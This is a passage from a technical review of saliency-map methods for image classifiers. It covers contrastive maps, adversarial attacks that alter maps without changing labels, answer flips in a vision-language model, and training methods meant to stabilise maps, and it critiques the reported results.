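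The advantage of the weighted map fades when one class dominates. For images whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive pixels gave the top class a share of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the weighted map. A weighted map might therefore outline the whole object early in a perturbation sequence, then narrow to a distinguishing part as the second class's probability approaches that of the top class.

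Grad-CAM also works poorly on some networks. On a vision transformer, most of its maps bore no visible relation to the image. A method that traces the transformer's attention back to the input worked better. In a picture of pad thai, for example, it highlighted rice and noodles separately.

### When the contrast class changes

A contrastive map can jump without a label change if the software replaces the class it compares against. The methods differ in this respect.

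| Method | Question | Runner-up changes, label stays | Label changes from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLRP | Why A rather than the others on average? | no jump | map switches to B against the others |
| CASE | Why A rather than the classes usually confused with it? | no jump | target and confused classes both switch |
| Loss gradient | Why P rather than Q? | no jump while Q is fixed | no jump while Q is fixed |
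| Max contrast | Why A rather than the runner-up? | jump | signs reverse |
| Weighted contrast | Why A rather than its likeliest competitors? | gradual change | signs roughly reverse if A and B dominate |

These entries assume that the underlying class maps change smoothly and that the software always explains the top class, except for the loss gradient, where the user chooses Q.

In the four-pixel example, B overtakes A after 2.22 steps, and the max-contrast gradient map changes sign, from (3, −3, −1, 0) to (−3, 3, 1, 0). After 2.92 steps, C overtakes A for second place. The label is still B, but the map changes to (1, 3, −1, −5) because it now compares B with C.

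Contrasting the same two classes at every step avoids these jumps. With gradient-times-input, the contrast map for A against B is (1.8, −1.5, −0.2, 0) at step 2 and (1.5, −1.65, −0.2, 0) at step 3. These two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.41 for the displayed maps at the same steps. The contrast map's total falls from 0.10 to −0.35 as B overtakes A.

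## Saliency maps that change while the label stays the same

A saliency map can change a great deal even when the label does not. The attack by Ghorbani and colleagues searches for a barely visible perturbation that changes the map as much as possible while keeping the top class the same. The map is for the same class throughout, so none of the change comes from switching classes.

### Attacking the map

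Ghorbani and colleagues first divide each map by its sum, so the attack has to change the map's pattern and not just its strength. With $I(x)$ for the resulting map and $f(x)$ for the top class, the attacker looks for

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \;\; f(x+\delta) = f(x),$$

where $D$ measures how different the two maps are. They tried three versions of $D$. The top-$k$ attack lowers the total importance of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can. The targeted attack raises the total importance of a region that the attacker chooses.

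Each step resembles a step of PGD, except that it increases $D$ instead of a classification loss. The steps don't keep the label fixed, so after the last one the attack discards every image whose label has changed and returns the remaining image with the largest $D$. The steps require second derivatives of the logit, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when computing the perturbation. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

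The attacks targeted plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares an image's activations with those of a reference image and traces the differences back to the pixels. The main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 reduced the average overlap between the top 1,000 pixels before and after the change to below 30% for all three methods. The top-$k$ and mass-centre attacks reduced overlap and rank correlation much further, with little effect on the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods. In one targeted example, the attack moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

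The overlap figure for random noise overstates what a viewer would notice, because the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

Ghorbani and colleagues plotted the effects of their attacks as curves. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) applies the same attack to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and reports numerically how similar the saliency maps remain. GradSHAP is related to integrated gradients but uses several baselines.

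| Saliency method | Top-$k$ overlap after attack | Kendall correlation after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 13.7% | 0.10 |
| GradSHAP | 4.5% | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.3% | 0.49 |

### Why curvature allows this

How fast a gradient map changes depends on the curvature of the logit. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of the logit's second derivatives. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of a smooth network,

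$$\nabla z(x+\delta) - \nabla z(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad z(x+\delta) - z(x) \approx \nabla z(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta .$$

In a linear classifier, $H$ is zero, so the gradient maps in the four-pixel example never changed. In a curved network, an attacker can choose a $\delta$ perpendicular to the gradient of the margin. The margin then stays the same to a first approximation, but the map can change. A network with 150,528 input values has 150,527 independent directions perpendicular to that gradient.

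Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the role of dimension with a single unit, $z = g(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$. The perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes this gradient by a relative amount proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels if the $L_2$ length of $w$ stays fixed. However, the perturbation multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so a saliency map divided by the sum of its entries doesn't change. The example therefore explains a change in the gradient's strength, but not the change in pattern that the attack requires.

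A saliency map's pattern can change only if there are at least two features. Suppose class A's logit is $4\max(x_1, x_2)$, as after a max-pooling layer, and class B's is always 1. For pixel values of 0.51 and 0.50, A's logit is 2.04 and its gradient map is (4, 0). Darkening the first pixel by 0.01 and brightening the second by 0.01 leaves A's logit and its margin of 1.04 over B unchanged, but the map becomes (0, 4). Each pixel has changed by less than 3 on the 0–255 scale. The integrated gradients map with a black baseline also switches from the first pixel to the second, because the brighter pixel in the image is also brighter along the whole line from the baseline.

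This reversal is one of the jumps between linear regions described earlier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) claims that attacks on ReLU networks can make the change in the map arbitrarily large. This cannot be right for the gradient map of a fixed network, because the network has finitely many linear regions and therefore finitely many gradients.

Softplus turns the jump into a gradual change. Since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, we can replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ with the softplus $\log(1 + e^{\beta t})/\beta$. With $\beta = 50$, the maps before and after the swap are (2.49, 1.51) and (1.51, 2.49). Their cosine similarity is 0.89, compared with 0 for the original maps.

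Curvature also depends on training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that a higher learning rate favours networks with less curvature, which have steadier gradient maps. They compute the maps from log-probabilities, which removes anything added equally to all logits. Raising the learning rate adds almost no training time, whereas penalising curvature directly made training about four times as slow. Their proof assumes that training is close to convergence and that a certain signal-to-noise ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises. The benefit often does not extend to the attention maps of vision transformers, which show how strongly the network weights each patch.

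### A poor warning of label changes

A large change in a map is therefore not a reliable sign that the label will soon change. In the max-pooling example, the map reverses while the margin stays at 1.04. In the random-noise test, most of the top pixels changed on average but the labels did not. *eXIAA* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on maps need the network's weights and several steps, so natural distortions are unlikely to match them, but random noise needs neither. The label can also change while the class maps stay the same, as it does twice in the four-pixel classifier.

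For some methods there is a guarantee in one direction. If a map's entries add up to the logit, Singh and colleagues show that

$$|z_c(x) - z_c(x')| \le \sum_i \big| M^c_i(x) - M^c_i(x') \big| .$$

A logit therefore cannot change by more than its map does. For B to overtake A, the two class maps must together change in total by at least the original gap between their logits. But a map can change without changing its logit. In the max-pooling example, the gradient-times-input map changes by 4.08 in total while the logit stays the same. Using the bound also requires unscaled maps for both classes, and anyone who has those can read the margin directly.

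### Unchanged answers in vision-language models

*Same Answer, Different Representations* looks for changes in a model's internal representations that the label does not show. An internal representation, or embedding, is the list of activations that a model computes at some layer. Unlike a class map, it does not assign importance to pixels or explain a particular answer. Representations and maps can also change separately. In a network with only linear layers, the activations change with every image but the gradient maps do not. In the max-pooling example, the map reverses although the pixel values barely change.

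The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, on multiple-choice questions about images. The researchers compared the log-probabilities of the answer options instead of letting the model write an answer, so random variation in its writing could not cause flips.

| Change to the image | Altered images with a flip | Original images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 16.8% |
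| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Text naming another answer | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty text box | 4.3% | 4.4% |

The last column depends on the number of attempts, which was eight per image for shifts but only two for rotations. Across all the perturbations, the answer flipped at least once for 37.6% of images. The overlay text always named an option that the model had not chosen, such as "Answer is C". It caused three times as many flips as random text, which suggests that the model responded to its meaning, but it changed only 10.7% of initially correct answers.

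A rotation can change the correct answer to a question about position. A smaller check on 100 images from another dataset used distortions that do not change positions. Blur flipped 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while changes in brightness or contrast flipped at most 1.8%.

To measure internal change, the researchers compared final-layer activations just before the answer to an open question. The cosine similarity between activations for the original and altered images was 0.989 for shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for text naming another answer. They also compared the embeddings of freely written answers. Shifts moved the embedding by 4% of the average distance between unrelated images, rotations by 9% and the text by 78%.

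The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes differences in the wording of the answers and does not hold for every model. For Gemma-3-4B, the corresponding figures work out to 18% for the text and 20% for rotations, which contradicts the paper's claim that the perturbations rank in the same order across model families.

The averages also appear to include the answers that flipped. This matters little for shifts, where 94% of answers stayed the same. For the text overlays, the 19% of answers that flipped could account for all of the activation movement before the answer only if their average cosine similarity were about 0.30. The activations therefore probably moved in many cases where the answer did not change.

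Such movement makes an answer less stable only when it narrows the gap between the leading options, as with the logits of an image classifier. Larger models were more accurate but not more stable. From Gemma-3-4B to Gemma-3-12B, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, and the share of images with at least one flip rose from 47% to 67%.

### Training gradients to resemble the image

Singh and colleagues tried to make maps more stable by training the network so that its gradient looks like the image. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the correct class's logit. Adding and subtracting the two images gives

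$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert \le \lVert g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta) \rVert + \lVert g(x) - x \rVert + \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

If the gradient is close to the image both before and after a small perturbation, the gradient cannot have changed much, because the image has not. This closeness is sufficient for a stable gradient but not necessary, since a linear classifier's gradient is the same for all images, whether or not it is close to them.

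The training loss uses the cosine distance $d_c = 1 - \cos(\nabla z_c(x), x)$ for the correct class $y$ and the highest-scoring wrong class $k$:

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,d_y - d_k}\big).$$

The loss $L_{\text{attr}}$ falls when the correct class's gradient becomes more similar to the image or the wrong class's gradient becomes less similar to it. Three steps of projected gradient ascent perturb each training image to increase $L_{\text{attr}}$. The network then trains on the perturbed image, using cross-entropy loss plus half of $L_{\text{attr}}$.

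The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD and the new method. "Overlap" is the top-$k$ overlap of integrated-gradients maps under Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, and "accuracy" is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Both attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Ordinary: overlap | Ordinary: accuracy | Adversarial: overlap | Adversarial: accuracy | Aligned: overlap | Aligned: accuracy |
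|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 0% | 69.0% | 44.1% | 92.9% | 37.6% |
| House numbers | 60.4% | 0% | 39.7% | 50.1% | 61.4% | 43.6% |
| Traffic signs | 68.7% | 19.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 84.7% |
| Flowers | 38.2% | 0% | 80.8% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 33.1% |

The networks with the most stable saliency maps differ from those with the most stable labels. Adversarial training gives the highest accuracy under PGD on all four datasets, but aligned gradients give the highest saliency map overlap on three. On the house-number dataset, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 50% but reduces overlap by a third.

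On the other datasets, adversarial training makes the saliency maps more stable, even though its loss has no term for them. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* notes that adversarially trained networks often have sharper and sparser gradients, so both effects may come from the same changes in the network. The aligned networks also learned to classify perturbed images, so we can't determine from their gain over ordinary training how much the maps contributed.

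### Aligning activation maps with AR2

AR2, the repair method of Zhang and colleagues, works on class activation maps. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, as a reference and trains a second copy, $\theta$. For a clean image $x$ and its corrupted version $x'$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CAM}} = \sum_{c} \Big[ \mathrm{MSE}\big(M^c_\theta(x),\, M^c_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x)\big) + a\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(M^c_\theta(x'),\, M^c_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x)\big) \Big],$$

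where MSE is the mean squared error and $a$ is a weight close to 1. The sum covers the top three classes of each image on CIFAR and the top five on ImageNet. This stage updates only the convolutional layers. AR2 alternates it with ordinary fine-tuning on clean and corrupted images.

The table gives the mean corruption error, a scaled error rate that can exceed 100 for individual corruptions. AugMix is an earlier method that trains on mixtures of altered images.

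| Test set | Original network | Fine-tuning only | AugMix | AR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 94.2 | 82.0 | 42.5 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 73.2 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 48.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 76.4 | not reported | 64.1 | 54.0 |

The comparison with AugMix favours AR2, which trains a separate network for each of the 15 corruptions, using examples of that corruption. Error on clean ImageNet images ranged from 23.8% to 24.5%, compared with 23.9% originally.

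The comparison with fine-tuning alone is more informative, and it suggests that the map loss makes a large difference. But fine-tuning alone reduced the error for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C only from 186 to 166, which is surprisingly little for a network trained on the same kind of noise. A better-tuned baseline might therefore narrow the gap.

There is also a simpler explanation than steadier attention. The ResNets that Zhang and colleagues used have the property described earlier, that a class's unscaled activation map averages to its logit minus the bias. The square of an average difference cannot exceed the average of the squared differences, so as long as the last layer stays the same and the loss uses unscaled maps,

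$$\big(z^c_\theta(x') - z^c_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x)\big)^2 \le \mathrm{MSE}\big(M^c_\theta(x'),\, M^c_{\theta_{\text{ref}}}(x)\big).$$

If the error is 0.01, for example, the logit on the corrupted image is within 0.1 of its value on the clean image. The loss therefore directly stabilizes the leading logits, regardless of where in the image the evidence lies. A control that matched only the logits would show whether matching the location adds anything, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. They also provide only example pictures, without measuring map stability.

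### Keeping the same regions after a flip

*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into regions and searches for a small set that supports the predicted class, rather than using gradient maps. The search starts from a black image and repeatedly adds the region that raises a combined score the most. It stops when the selected regions alone give the class a score of 0.7.

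They then mirror the image and train the network so that the mirrored regions $r^*_1, \dots, r^*_k$ would win the same search in the same order. Let $q_i(r)$ be the combined score at step $i$ if the search adds region $r$, $C_i$ the other regions still available, $\eta$ a required lead, and $s$ the class's score on the final set of mirrored regions. The two loss terms are

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{r \in C_i} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r) - q_i(r^*_i) + \eta\big)}{\sum_i |C_i|}, \qquad L_{\text{stop}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7 - s + \eta).$$

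Jiao and colleagues add a weighted sum of these terms to the cross-entropy loss. They omit these terms for images that the network misclassifies, classifies with low confidence, or can recognise only from a large area.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, map stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. For the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points.

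Stability here is the area the two sets of regions share, divided by the area they cover together. If they cover more than two-thirds of the image, the score is multiplied by the fraction left uncovered. This penalty favours small regions, and training made the regions smaller. Before training, the regions covered 55% of the image on average, and two independently placed regions of that size would score about 0.08 by chance. The paper gives the average after training as both 24% and 37%, for which the chance scores are 0.14 and 0.23. Much of the rise in stability could therefore come from smaller regions rather than better alignment.

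The model with steadier maps also had steadier labels. Its error on ImageNet-P was 17.36, compared with 19.51 for the pretrained ViT-B/16 (the name of this metric is marked in the text as still needing verification). But CGC, an older method that trains for consistent gradient-based maps, reached 17.38, and its map stability on the 100-class subset was only 0.13. The error and map stability figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that a network can gain about the same label stability without steadier maps by this measure.

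Four other methods in the comparison aim for more stable or interpretable explanations, and all four raised the ImageNet-P error, to between 21.95 and 23.69. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models for these methods themselves, for only two epochs, so other settings might have given better results.

The new loss also acts on the class scores, because $L_{\text{stop}}$ directly rewards a high score for the correct class on part of the mirrored image. This could make the label more stable even if the network still relied more on other regions. Average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, although ConvNeXt-B's accuracy fell slightly on crops and rotations.

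### When a map should change

All three training methods try to reduce changes in the map. When an image is mirrored, however, the map should move with the object, and the loss of Jiao and colleagues allows for this. The map may also need to move when a corruption hides evidence. If snow covers a dog's face and the network recognises the dog by its body, an accurate map should move to the body, but AR2's loss would pull it back to the face.

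Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that each map in their attack correctly shows how sensitive the network is to tiny changes in that map's image, so the fragility lies in the network and not in the saliency method. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise objects that such tests of saliency methods are affected by the network's own vulnerability to attacks, and warns that overlap and rank measures may penalise changes unfairly.

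A map can be correct in this sense and still mislead a viewer. In the max-pooling example, the first map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Yet setting that pixel to zero lowers A's logit only from 2.04 to 2.00, because max-pooling then selects the second pixel. Either pixel can support the label almost equally well before and after the swap, so the map's reversal greatly exaggerates the change in the evidence.

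Stable maps can also highlight the wrong pixels, as in the malware study. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) similarly argues that training for stable maps does not guarantee that the network uses the right features. To test whether a map should have changed, researchers can hide the regions highlighted before and after the perturbation, separately and together, and measure how far the margin falls on each image.
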